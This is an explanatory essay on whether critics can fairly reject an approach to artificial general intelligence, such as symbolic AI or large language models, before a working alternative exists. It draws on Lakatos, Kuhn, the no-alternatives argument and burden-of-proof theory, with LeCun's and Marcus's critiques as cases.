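# Rejecting an approach to artificial general intelligence before a working alternative exists

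## What is being judged, and which verdicts are possible

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Researchers disagree about how to build one, and some hold that a leading approach, meaning a family of methods that share core ideas, will never produce it. People have said this about symbolic AI, neural networks and large language models. In the simplest version of this dispute, a critic says that an approach cannot produce general intelligence, and a defender challenges the critic to show one that can.

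Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who helped found modern neural network research, is the best-known critic of large language models. He told an audience in April 2026 that the expectation that they will reach human-level intelligence is "complete BS", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He proposes "world models" instead, which predict the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop them. But he does not yet have a working alternative, meaning one that already does what the rejected approach failed to do. He said that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path.

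The psychologist Gary Marcus, another critic, often hears the defender's reply. When a forum user named trott supported him, another user complained that Marcus spends nearly all his energy attacking neural networks, and said it would be different "if he had something to show for it", such as better benchmark scores from a rival method. People usually phrase the demand for an alternative this way, though an anonymous comment carries no authority.

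Whether the demand is fair depends on what the critic has said, and "this cannot yield general intelligence" doesn't specify, among other things, what counts as general intelligence. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, used "general intelligent action" to mean behaviour that suits the system's ends and adapts to its surroundings in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity. LeCun likewise counts competence in the physical world. One of his arguments, reported in IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese news report of a talk in Seoul, is that no company has built a fully self-driving car, although a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice. This is evidence against a claim to match everything people do, but much weaker evidence against a claim about intellectual work, since most of that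 work involves no driving.

### Three approaches

Symbolic AI builds programs that apply explicit rules, often rules of logic, to symbols that stand for things in the world. In Newell and Simon's account, the symbols are physical patterns that the system combines into expressions, which it can create, change, copy and destroy. To solve a problem, such a program needs a way to generate candidate solutions and a test that recognises a correct one. In chess the test is easy (checkmate), but nobody knows how to generate only winning moves, and there are far too many possible moves to try them all. The program therefore relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that steer it towards promising candidates. The General Problem Solver, an early program by Newell and Simon, compared descriptions of the current situation and the goal, and applied any available operation that reduced the difference between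 them.

Neural networks are inspired by the brain. Simple units pass numbers to one another along connections, and each connection has an adjustable strength, or weight. In the simplest version of the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed in the 1950s, an output unit multiplies each input x by its weight w and adds up the products. It assigns the inputs to one class if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ exceeds a threshold, and to the other class otherwise. The network learns from examples, without a programmer writing the rule that separates the classes. After each mistake, the training procedure shifts the weights a little in the direction that would have corrected it. Later networks have more layers of units between input and output, and they usually learn by backpropagation. This procedure works backwards from the output to calculate how a change in each weight would change the error, then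 adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. LeCun puts a typical training set at about 20 trillion tokens, and says that 20 to 30 trillion is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). Developers then train the model further, for example through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and the training favours the kind they prefer. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, lists the main discoveries behind current models. The list starts with neural networks in the 1950s and includes the transformer (2017), the network design that LLMs use. It ends with human feedback (2022) and chain of thought (2024), in which the model writes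 out intermediate steps before it answers.

LLMs are only one kind of neural network, so a critic can reject them without rejecting the others. LeCun and Marcus, the two best-known critics of LLMs, disagree about what is wrong with them. LeCun still supports other neural networks. He made his name with convolutional networks, a kind of neural network for processing images, and he plans to develop his world models through video data, as Fortune (2026) reported. Marcus objects more broadly to "pure" neural networks and wants hybrids that combine them with symbolic methods, as trott pointed out in defending him.

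### Theory, research programme and built system

"Approach" can mean a theory of what intelligence is or what produces it. Symbolic AI has an unusually clear theory of this kind. According to Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis, a physical symbol system, roughly the kind of machine described above, "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

The word "approach" can also refer to a research programme, the philosopher Imre Lakatos's term for a series of theories that share a core and differ in their supporting assumptions. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, long-standing critics of symbolic AI, divides the history of symbolic AI into three stages of about ten years. From 1955, researchers worked on representation and search and gave their programs as little knowledge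 as possible. From 1965, they turned to "microworlds", small closed domains such as a set of toy blocks, which they hoped to enlarge and join later. From about 1975, they tried to write down common sense. Throughout, researchers kept the idea that intelligence consists in manipulating symbols, but they greatly changed their view of how much a program had to know.

The word "approach" can also refer to a system that somebody has built, such as the General Problem Solver or Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, which around 1970 could obey commands in simple English about a world of blocks.

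A failure at one level need not be a failure at the next. Newell and Simon called every new program an experiment. They wrote that running a theorem prover a few times and looking inside it is enough to show that it has not overcome the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as problems get larger. They concluded that it was time for the next attempt, not that the hypothesis was in doubt. This is reasonable for a single program, which may simply be a poor one. But if a defender answers every failure this way, no experiment can count against the hypothesis.

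Critics make the opposite mistake when they treat a result about one class of systems as a verdict on a whole research programme. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs about what single-layer perceptrons could not compute. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, almost everyone in AI then assumed that neural networks were finished, although the proofs did not cover networks with more layers.

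### Five verdicts

Once it is clear what is on trial, there are at least five things a critic might be saying about it:

- The theory is false: its account of what produces intelligence is wrong.
- The approach is insufficient alone: without ideas of a different kind, it will not lead to AGI.
- It is not needed: engineers could reach AGI without using any of it.
- It is not worth more work: researchers and funders should put their effort elsewhere.
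- It is useless: there is no job for which anyone has reason to use it.

People often infer one of these verdicts from another, but few of the inferences are valid. The symbol system hypothesis, for instance, has two parts, necessity and sufficiency. Necessity means that any generally intelligent system will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. Finding a generally intelligent system that was not one would refute the hypothesis, but symbolic AI might still be a good way to reach AGI. Similarly, an approach may be insufficient on its own and still be necessary for AGI.

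Logic is a good test case because Minsky, a leading figure in symbolic AI, accepted some of the verdicts on it but not others. Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, judged purely logical systems "inherently deficient" because they cannot represent the uncertain, approximate and analogical links between things that people rely on when they form new hypotheses. This is why engineers could build robots that assembled intricate machinery under controlled factory conditions, but could not build one to help with ordinary housework. He also rejected the theory behind the purely logical approach. He thought that thinking comes from thousands of specialised subsystems put together by evolution, rather than from a few basic principles like those of physics.

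So Minsky judged the theory false and the approach insufficient on its own, but he rejected the other three verdicts. Symbolic methods already had many successful applications in technical fields. They were good at systematic search, rearranging the parts of a complicated situation, and supervising interdependent subgoals. He thought the neural networks of the time could do none of this, so a versatile machine would need both kinds of method. He wanted more research on symbolic representations of knowledge, and above all on ways to combine them with networks.

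This position is consistent, but parts of it are now outdated. Minsky thought that networks with little built-in structure could not cope with the nested structures that parsing requires, but LLMs now handle language and write programs well. Even LeCun grants that they excel at coding and mathematics, according to IT之家's report from Seoul. Minsky's mistake was about what networks can do, and it doesn't change the distinctions between the verdicts.

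Dreyfus and Dreyfus looked at much the same weaknesses and came much closer to saying that the work should stop. They argued that everyday common sense may have no theoretical structure that anyone could write down, and they called symbolic AI a degenerating programme, Lakatos's term for one whose revisions no longer predict anything new that turns out true.

Philosophers of science have terms for part of this difference. To accept a theory is to treat it as the best available description of its subject. To pursue it is to work on it because it seems worth developing, which takes less evidence. These definitions follow Barseghyan and Shaw's *How Can a Taxonomy of Stances Help Clarify Classical Debates* (2017). They add a third stance, use, which means applying a theory in practice, and argue that none of the three presupposes another. Physicists pursue string theories, for example, without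 accepting them or using them in practice. "The theory is false" is a reason against accepting it, "not worth more work" is a judgement about pursuit, and "useless" is one about use, so a good argument for one of these claims does not establish the others.

### The sufficiency claim

Most of the dispute is about whether an approach is sufficient. Its defenders have to claim that developing it further along its own lines will produce AGI. Newell and Simon made a slightly weaker claim. By "sufficient" they meant that any large enough physical symbol system "can be organized further to exhibit general intelligence". They did not say how to organize it or when this would happen.

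The words "along its own lines" are needed because a physical symbol system is a kind of universal machine. Given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any machine can, including the simulation of a neural network. If that network were generally intelligent, some symbol system would be too, but hardly anyone would call this a success for symbolic AI. The same question applies to LLMs. Alexander's list shows how much developers have already added to the basic network, and after enough additions it becomes hard to say whether the original approach has succeeded or something else has replaced it. LeCun's claim is easiest to assess where it is narrowest. In Fortune's report he says that nobody will reach human-level intelligence "by training LLMs or by training on text only", and the second half of that claim does not apply to a system that also learns from video.

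Denials of the sufficiency claim come in three strengths. "It has not produced AGI" describes the record so far. This currently does little to distinguish the two sides, because Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, one of the largest developers of LLMs, also puts human-level AGI five to ten years away in the same Fortune report. "It will not produce AGI" is a forecast that depends on money, time and competing ideas as well as on the approach itself. An approach capable of reaching AGI might never do so because a quicker one got there first. "It cannot produce AGI" covers every system that anyone could build along those lines, at any size. To support it, a critic needs an argument based on something all those systems share, because a list of failures is not enough by itself.

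Herbert Simon once predicted that within twenty years machines would be "capable of doing any work a man can do". Dreyfus and Dreyfus noted in 1988 that the twenty years had passed and AI had not even begun to fulfil the prediction. This refuted the forecast but not the claim that symbol systems can be generally intelligent, which had no deadline. LeCun's remarks also include different kinds of claim. The missing self-driving car is a fact about what AI has achieved so far, his statement that the next breakthrough will not come from LLMs is a forecast, and "never" is a claim of impossibility.

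### Where the demand for an alternative applies

"Then show us what does" is a weak answer to the verdict that an approach is insufficient alone, because the truth of that verdict does not depend on how other approaches are doing. Every current approach might be insufficient, and a critic who said so would be right without having an alternative to show. The critic still owes reasons, but a rival system is only one form they could take. Much the same goes for the verdict that the theory is false. The demand is somewhat stronger if the critic wants people to stop accepting the theory, because acceptance in Barseghyan and Shaw's sense is comparative, so a theory with serious faults can still be the best description available.

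The demand for a working alternative is strongest against someone who says an approach is not needed. This amounts to saying there is another way to AGI, so it is fair to ask what that way is. A system that reached AGI without the approach would settle the matter. Without such a system, a critic can point to human beings, but then has to show that human thought does not work as the approach describes.

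Whether an approach deserves more work is also a comparative question, since the same people and money could go to something else. A critic who says it does not should be able to name a better prospect. Requiring a working alternative would be too strict, because hardly any new line of research could begin under that rule. Investors, for example, put over $1 billion into AMI Labs based on a prospect. A single good application refutes the verdict that an approach is useless, whether or not a rival exists. The leading critics of LLMs do not go that far. LeCun calls them useful but fundamentally limited in Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry* (2026). Marcus also grants that they are useful, and calls them a "dress rehearsal" for AGI in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025).

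A more careful version of the demand treats the lack of rivals as evidence. Newell and Simon counted "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" in favour of their own. They considered psychological theories, from behaviourism to Gestalt theory, and objected that none had shown its mechanisms to be sufficient for intelligent behaviour in complex tasks, or was anywhere near as specific as a computer program. This was a fair criticism of those theories, but their survey left out the perceptron, which was both specific and a machine. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, Rosenblatt's research money had run out, and by 1970 only a few underfunded groups were still working on such networks. A lack of rivals is poor evidence for an approach if hardly anyone else has had the means to build a rival.

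## Whether a theory can be rejected before a better one exists

The demand for an alternative has a basis in the philosophy of science. In 1968 Imre Lakatos argued that scientists should not drop a theory, however badly it has failed, until they have a better one. If he was right about physics, critics who reject an approach to AGI without having a better one seem to be breaking a rule of good science.

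Lakatos was arguing against a rule he found in Karl Popper's work, that scientists should drop a theory if it fails a good test that others can repeat. Popper reasoned that no number of successful predictions proves a general theory, but one false prediction can contradict it. Scientists should therefore propose bold theories, say in advance which results would count against them, and try hard to get those results. According to Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Popper regarded failure in such a test as generally final, whereas later evidence could still overturn a good verdict.

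Under this rule, a critic can reject a theory without offering an alternative. The rule has a sensible purpose, because Popper feared that scientists who could ignore any inconvenient observation could defend any theory. He did not think that a failed test logically disproves a theory, and he saw some value in stubbornness, since people who give up a theory too early never find out what it can do. Lakatos therefore treated the strict rule, which he called "naive falsificationism", as only one part of Popper's thought.

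### Lakatos's argument

A theory predicts very little by itself. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation do not tell an astronomer what will be in the sky tonight, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) points out. The astronomer has to add assumptions about the positions, masses and speeds of the bodies involved. So an observation O follows only from a theory T together with auxiliary assumptions A, and a failed prediction has this form:

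- If T and A are both true, we will observe O.
- We do not observe O.
- Therefore T and A are not both true.

When an observation contradicts a combination of theories, logic alone cannot show which of them is false. Lakatos imagined the radio telescope at Jodrell Bank tracking satellites around a distant star and finding them where they could not be if the best theory of gravity were true. The astronomers have worked out these positions from radio signals, using a theory about how such signals travel. They could reject either the theory of gravity or the theory of radio signals, so they have to decide which to treat as established.

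Lakatos's second premise is that every theory faces counterexamples from the start. If a counterexample were enough to eliminate a theory, he wrote, "we would eliminate all science instantly". Copernicus published his Sun-centred astronomy in 1543. If the Earth moves round the Sun, the nearest stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones over the year, but nobody could see this shift. Astronomers first detected it in 1838, long after they had accepted that the Earth moves. Newton's theory of gravity also began with a large number of known anomalies.

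Lakatos distinguished refuting a theory from rejecting it. A refutation shows that the theory conflicts with the evidence and that some assumption needs to change, while rejection is the decision to drop the theory. He thought a counterexample justifies rejection only when there is a rival theory that predicts more than the old one and some of its extra predictions have been confirmed. His rule was "There must be no elimination without the acceptance of a better theory." The better theory may have counterexamples too. When physicists replaced Newton's theory with Einstein's, they knew of evidence against both.

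The two premises are hard to dispute, and they show that a single counterexample is not enough, but the final step is weaker. Lakatos showed that a failed prediction needs further support before it can refute a theory, but he didn't show that only a rival theory can provide it. Scientists can also test the auxiliary assumptions separately. If each of these passes and the prediction still fails, they have good reason to suspect the theory, whether or not anyone can replace it. Lakatos answered, correctly, that the list of assumptions behind a prediction is indefinitely long, so there is always another one to blame. This means only that logic can't force anyone to give up a theory, not that it is reasonable to keep it.

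### Mercury and chlorine

Lakatos's best-known example is the orbit of Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slowly from one orbit to the next, and the shift differs from what Newton's theory predicts. An unknown body pulling on Mercury could have explained the difference, but there seemed to be none. Astronomers knew about the problem for decades but kept Newton's theory until Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the motion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos thought they had been right to wait, even though Newton's theory turned out to be wrong.

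An earlier problem with the Moon helps to explain why. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) recalls that for sixty years after Newton's first calculation, the predicted motion of the Moon's perigee, its closest point to the Earth, was only half of what astronomers observed. Some people proposed changing Newton's law of gravity. Then in 1750 the mathematician Alexis Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the mathematics used to apply the law, not in the law itself. Only one of the two discrepancies came from an error in the theory, and for a long time astronomers had no reliable way to tell the difference.

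Einstein's theory gave the right motion for Mercury without any extra body, which showed that the fault lay in Newton's theory and not in a missing planet. Lakatos thought this was typical, and that experiments usually seem decisive only after a rival theory has explained them. Scientists had known of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, for nearly a century before it helped settle the dispute about atoms. A successful rival is therefore very good evidence about where the fault lies, but it is not the only kind. In the Moon's case, Clairaut found the fault without a rival to Newton's theory.

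Lakatos's other main example is about atomic weights. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, in units of the weight of hydrogen. He knew that many measurements disagreed with this and blamed impure samples. His followers spent decades finding better ways to purify the elements. But they kept measuring chlorine at about 35.5, and in 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded that Prout's idea had no foundation.

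Stas's measurement was accurate, but it refutes Prout only if the sample was a pure element. Chemists believed it was because it had been through every purification procedure they had. They assumed that chemical methods can separate any two pure elements. Early in the twentieth century, Ernest Rutherford's school found that this was false, because two kinds of atom can behave identically in every chemical reaction and still differ in weight. About three quarters of chlorine atoms have a weight close to 35 and the rest are close to 37, so the average is (3 × 35 + 37) ÷ 4 = 35.5. William Crookes had suggested in 1886 that some atomic weights might be averages, although the theories he built on this idea were wrong.

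The story is a good argument against treating one measurement as final, but it gives less support to the rule about better theories. Chemists settled the matter by finding the false assumption, without having to replace Prout's theory. The version that survived also differed somewhat from the one Stas had attacked, because it relied on a new idea of what a pure element is. Lakatos chose the example knowing how it ended. Many theories that conflict with careful measurements are false, and a chemist in 1860 could not know whether Prout's was one of them.

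The rule still allows scientists to leave a programme, as Stas did in the example when he grew tired of it. Lakatos accepted that setbacks like those in the example lead most scientists to shelve a programme or join another. He objected only to declaring the programme objectively finished. A researcher who has lost faith in an approach to AGI can therefore stop working on it, and say so, without contradicting anything in Lakatos's paper.

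### Kuhn's version

Thomas Kuhn reached a similar conclusion from the history of science. He used the word "paradigm" for the shared theory, methods and model solutions that guide research in a mature field. He argued that most research consists of solving puzzles within the paradigm, and that when a scientist fails to solve one, colleagues blame the scientist and not the paradigm. Even after long and serious trouble, scientists do not give up the paradigm without a replacement. Kuhn wrote that "the decision to reject one paradigm is always simultaneously the decision to accept another."

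This is well supported as a description of what scientists have usually done, and Mercury is one of Kuhn's own cases. But what scientists usually do is not necessarily what they ought to do. Kuhn also made the stronger claim that once a field has its first paradigm, there can be no research without one. On his view, a person who rejects a paradigm without replacing it has rejected science itself, and colleagues will see that person as the carpenter who blames his tools.

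This would be a serious charge against a critic who has no alternative, but it applies only to a field with a single paradigm. AI has had several competing approaches for most of its history, and a researcher who leaves one can usually join another. LeCun rejects large language models as a route to human-level intelligence but still works on neural networks.

Kuhn also asked for less than the defenders of AI approaches do. He said scientists need a candidate replacement before they abandon a paradigm, but the candidate need not have succeeded yet at everything its predecessor failed to do. He described crises that end without a replacement, too. Sometimes even radical new approaches fail to solve a problem, and scientists conclude that nobody can solve it in the present state of the field. They label it and leave it to a later generation with better tools. Someone who says that no current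 approach will produce AGI is recommending much the same thing.

### Whether Lakatos allowed exceptions

If a theory could never be rejected before a better one existed, people would have to keep holding a theory that has failed repeatedly, simply because nobody has thought of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes a theory with "all the hallmarks of falsehood" preferable to "undeluded ignorance", that is, to admitting that one does not know. The ancient sceptics thought it better to believe nothing than to believe something that may be false.

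Lakatos may not have held the rule in this form. His 1968 sentence is categorical, though a footnote refers to "a slight qualification" in another paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that he meant it without exception, because he complained elsewhere that Marxism had never successfully predicted a striking new fact. Marxism had predicted that workers would become absolutely poorer and that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrially developed society, and its supporters explained these failures away. He seems to have thought that people could reasonably give up Marxism, and he did not first ask for a better theory of the fate of capitalism. He probably agreed with Popper that nobody can predict the course of history on that scale, in which case no such theory could exist.

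This is an inference from one example, and Lakatos never withdrew the sentence. But the 1968 paper is less strict in places. Near the end, Lakatos wrote that a critic can undermine a programme with "dogged patience", and that "usually" only criticism backed by a rival programme has major successes, which leaves room for exceptions. Anyone who cites Lakatos against a critic of AI should mention both the rule and the doubt about it. The most natural exception would be a programme whose predictions keep failing, though whether any approach to AI fits that description is a separate question.

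### The only game in town

Some defenders go further and treat the lack of alternatives as a reason to believe the theory. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used this argument in 1975 to defend the view that people think in an inner language, with symbols that combine according to rules as words do in a sentence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, he argued that the only remotely plausible models of thinking are computational, and that such models must represent things in a medium structured like a language. Since "remotely plausible theories are better than no theories at all", Fodor concluded that we are provisionally committed to a language of thought.

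The argument held only provisionally, because it depended on there being no rival theory. In the 1980s neural networks became popular as models of the mind, and they did not presuppose sentence-like symbols. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn replied that networks could not explain certain features of thought. For instance, people who can think that Bill is boring and Fred is funny can also think that Fred is funny and Bill is boring. Once there was a second theory, the absence of rivals could no longer support the first, and this reply, whatever its merits, argues from evidence about thinking instead.

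A formal version of the argument is harder to dismiss. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) asked whether failure to find a rival can raise the probability of a theory that nobody can test. Physicists are in this position with string theory, whose characteristic effects are far beyond what present experiments can detect.

Let T be the claim that the theory is empirically adequate, which means that it agrees with all past and future observations. Let F be the fact that scientists have searched hard for an alternative, for a long time, and found none. The theory does not predict F, since it is about particles and not about the luck of physicists. The connection runs through an unknown number, Y, of alternatives that fit the existing data, satisfy the same theoretical constraints and make different predictions about future experiments. If Y is small, a search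 is more likely to find nothing. If Y is small, it is also more likely that scientists have already hit on an adequate theory, because there were fewer wrong ones to hit on. So F is evidence that Y is small, which in turn is evidence for T. In symbols:

P(T | F) > P(T)

The proof needs five assumptions. Once we know Y, learning F must not change the probability of T. The difficulty of the problem must be independent of Y. The probability of an empty search must never rise with the number of alternatives or fall with the difficulty of the problem. The probability of T must never rise with the number of alternatives. Finally, there must be some uncertainty about Y, and its value must make some difference to these probabilities. The result holds even if Y might be infinite, as long as we are not certain that it is.

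This result is modest because it shows that the probability goes up but not by how much. A search may also find nothing because the problem is too hard for the people working on it, a possibility Dawid and colleagues discuss. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the alternatives may be few or many, the problem may be easy or hard, and all four combinations are equally likely at the start. The table gives the chance that a search finds nothing in each case.

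| | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Few alternatives | 80% | 100% |
| Many alternatives | 20% | 90% |

Suppose also that the theory has a 60% chance of being adequate if there are few alternatives and a 10% chance if there are many. Its overall chance is 35% before the search and about 41% after a search that finds no alternatives. But the chance that the problem is hard rises more, from 50% to about 66%, so it would be a mistake to treat the search mainly as evidence that the theory is right.

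McGinn holds these two conclusions together in *Fodor's RTM*, a discussion of Fodor's wider theory of mental representation. He thinks the theory is the only one we have, but still finds it reasonable to say that the thinking mind may turn out to be a complete mystery to human beings.

Other philosophers have disputed how much the theorem achieves. Herzberg (2014), in *A Note on "The No Alternatives Argument"*, proved a more general version that does not assume that difficulty is independent of the number of alternatives, and explored the argument's limits. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objected that the proof begs the question against empiricists, because it can persuade only people who already accept that a theory can gain support without empirical tests. Tushar Menon argued that the effect is significant only if one starts with implausible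 probabilities for the number of alternatives. Dawid (2021) replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the necessary probabilities are plausible in a successful research field.

Even if Dawid is right about this, the argument cannot help a theory that has already failed. T is the claim that the theory agrees with past and future observations. If an established observation contradicts the theory, the probability of T is zero, and failing to find an alternative does not raise it. The argument can support a theory that has had no chance to be tested, but Lakatos was writing about a different situation.

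### The best of a bad lot

Scientists often infer that a theory is true because it explains the evidence better than its competitors. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected in 1989 that this inference only compares the theories people happen to have proposed, so the winner may be the best of a bad lot. To believe the winner, scientists need a further reason to think that the truth is probably among the candidates, and the comparison cannot provide one.

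Van Fraassen said only that the lot "may well be" bad, though he is sometimes misread as claiming that the true theory is probably missing. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), van Fraassen among them, pointed out this wording in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*. They thought the weaker claim was enough, since whoever draws the inference has to show that the truth is likely to be among the options.

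Many of the replies amend the inference. *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* describes one amendment, which requires the best explanation to also meet some minimum standard. Under that condition, a bad theory does not become believable just because it has no competitors. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots*, argues that a properly stated version of the inference escapes the objection. But his version requires justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, so people can use it only fairly late in an inquiry. Neither amendment is much help to someone who says that an approach to AGI must be right because nobody has shown a better one. Researchers still disagree about what general intelligence is, which does not suggest that the inquiry has reached a late stage.

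In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued from the history of science that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists accepted, even though those theories fitted the evidence at the time as well as the ones they held. He called these theories unconceived alternatives. In the case of Mercury, a physicist before Einstein could have said truthfully that there was no serious alternative to Newton's theory, but would have been wrong to conclude that the theory was correct.

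Dawid and colleagues have a partial answer to this. If there were many unconceived alternatives, the one theory that scientists did think of would be unlikely to keep passing tests. Each success is therefore some evidence that alternatives are few. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the theory's successes, so it can't support a theory that keeps failing its tests.

The history of AI is another reason for caution. When Fodor made his argument, perceptrons had existed since the 1950s, but few researchers were still working on them. The lack of rivals he pointed to, like the one Newell and Simon cited a year later, was partly a result of what AI researchers had chosen to work on.

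### What carries over to AI

Astronomers had a practical reason to keep a faulty theory. They had to calculate where the planets would be, and giving up Newton's laws because they mispredicted Mercury's orbit would have left them with nothing as good for the other planets. Before Copernicus, people also needed astronomy for their calendars, which Kuhn mentions as one reason the old system's errors mattered so much. But astronomers only needed to use a theory, and they could have calculated with Newton's laws while believing them false.

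Nobody needs a false theory of intelligence in the same way. A company that sells a language model needs the model to work, but it doesn't need further development of such models to lead to AGI. A programmer who stops believing that it will can keep using the model as before.

Those who have to plan for AGI, such as governments and investors, have the best claim to need such a theory, because they need some view about when AGI may arrive and what it will be like. But they can plan around the view that nobody knows how to build it and somebody may find out soon, which is safer than relying on a date from a theory they have good reason to doubt. So the practical argument for keeping a failed theory until a better one arrives, which was never a very strong reason to believe the theory, mostly fails in AI.

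Some of Lakatos's reasoning does apply here. When a language model fails at a task, the fault may lie in the training data, the size of the model, its later training or the way the tester put the question. Critics therefore have to show that the approach itself is responsible, which they cannot do just by counting failures. The clearest way would be to build a different kind of system that succeeded with the same data and computing power, much as Einstein's theory showed that Newton's was at fault by explaining Mercury's orbit. But critics can also vary the other possible causes one at a time and see whether the failure persists, which takes care and money but doesn't require a rival system.

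In Lakatos's account, a better theory has to predict more than the old one, so it should not lose what the old one got right. A critic who offers a new theory of intelligence should therefore be able to explain why language models are so good at programming and mathematics. A critic who says only that such models will not be sufficient for AGI does not have to explain this, because a system can be very good at some things and still be unable to do others.

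The demand for a working alternative is most reasonable when researchers are choosing what to work on. Even then, a critic only has to name a promising direction. Lakatos supports the critic here, since he held that one must treat "budding programmes leniently" because new theories begin with many failures and need time to overcome them. A defender of language models who relies on Lakatos cannot also insist that a young rival such as LeCun's world models should already have better benchmark scores. The same leniency would have given neural networks more time and money after 1969.

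## Who bears the burden of proof, and how much failure proves

When a defender asks for a working alternative, the critic can answer that the defender must show that the approach works. They are then arguing about the burden of proof, which covers who must supply evidence for a claim and how strong that evidence must be before people may rely on the claim. Courts have explicit rules about this, and philosophers have tried to work out which of those rules apply to arguments outside court.

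### Burden of proof in court

Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, gives the general rule in law as "He who asserts must prove." In a criminal trial, the prosecutor asserts that the defendant is guilty and has to prove it. The defence can win by showing that the prosecutor's case is weak, without finding the real culprit.

The burden of proof can move between the sides during a trial. A defendant who pleads insanity has to prove it. Courts also use presumptions, rules that let them infer one fact from another until someone produces evidence against it. A court may presume that a missing person is dead if nobody has heard from them for more than seven years, and anyone who says otherwise then has to produce some evidence that the person is alive.

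The law also sets how strong the evidence must be. Walton lists three standards: a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Criminal courts use the highest because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to let a guilty one go free.

Some of these rules could easily have been different. In several American states, injured people who sue for negligence have to prove that they were not careless themselves, while in England and other states the defendant has to prove that the injured person was careless. The burden is assigned partly for fairness and convenience, so who bears it is not evidence about what happened.

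### Burden of proof in argument

Outside court, there is usually nobody to assign the burden of proof. Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop whose *Elements of Rhetoric* still influences the subject, gave the presumption to existing institutions and prevailing opinions, so anyone who wanted a change had to make the case for it. Walker objects in *Whately on Presumption and Burden of Proof* that this system is arbitrary and that Whately used it to justify his own religious beliefs.

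Both sides in a dispute about AI could claim Whately's presumption. The defender can say that language models are the leading approach, and the critic can say that no machine has ever had general intelligence. At most, the presumption is a reason for laboratories to keep building language models until someone gives them a reason to stop. It is not evidence that the models will lead to AGI, which would itself be an enormous change.

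Walton's own method is more useful here because it starts from what each person has set out to show. In what he calls a dispute, one side defends a claim and the other defends its negation, so both have something to prove. In a "weakly opposed difference of opinion", one side defends a claim and the other only doubts it, so the burden of proof falls entirely on the first.

People who argue about an approach to AGI often mix up three statements:

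- It will work.
- It cannot work.
- No one has shown that it will work.

Anyone who claims that an approach will work, or that it cannot work, needs evidence. When LeCun says that training on text alone will never lead to human-level intelligence, he is in a dispute in Walton's sense and has as much to prove as his opponents. Saying that no one has shown the approach will work is instead a claim about the arguments given so far. A critic can support it by showing where those arguments fail, without offering a theory of intelligence or a rival system. But the critic has to look at the best arguments available, because finding flaws in only the weak ones does not show much.

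Whately warned people in a strong position not to give it up by accident. He compared those who do to an army that could easily hold its fort but marches out and loses in the open field. A critic who points out that one approach lacks evidence makes this mistake by also promising that another will succeed. LeCun has taken on a second burden of proof by presenting world models as the way forward. If world models fail, he will have been wrong about them, but their failure will not show that language models are sufficient.

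The demand for an alternative can also lead a critic to take on a burden of proof that belongs to the other side. Walton discusses a similar move by a sportsman who, when accused of barbarity for killing hares or trout, replies, "Why do you feed on the flesh of harmless cattle?" Critics who start to defend their diet have let him change the subject. Walton advises them to make the sportsman show that it is inconsistent to eat meat and condemn hunting. Similarly, a critic of an AI approach can ask why the criticism would be true only if a better approach existed.

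### The argument from ignorance

An argument from ignorance concludes that a claim is true because nobody has proved it false, or false because nobody has proved it true. In disputes about AI, critics often conclude that an approach cannot work because no one has shown that it will, and defenders often conclude that it will work because no one has proved that it cannot. The mathematician and AI researcher Seymour Papert accused Hubert Dreyfus of a related mistake, which Papert called the "unthinkable fallacy".

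Such arguments are sometimes good. In one of Walton's examples, the FBI thoroughly investigates whether a man called Bob is a Soviet spy and finds nothing. This does not prove his innocence, but it is reasonable to conclude for now that he is not a spy, because the investigation would probably have found something if he were. Finding nothing in a careless investigation would be much weaker evidence.

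In another example, a customer says a dry cleaner lost her dress, but she has no receipt and the cleaner's books have no record of it. The judge reasonably rules for the cleaner, because the customer had to prove that she left the dress there, and the cleaner didn't have to prove that she hadn't. The judgment settles who has to pay, but she may still have left the dress at the shop.

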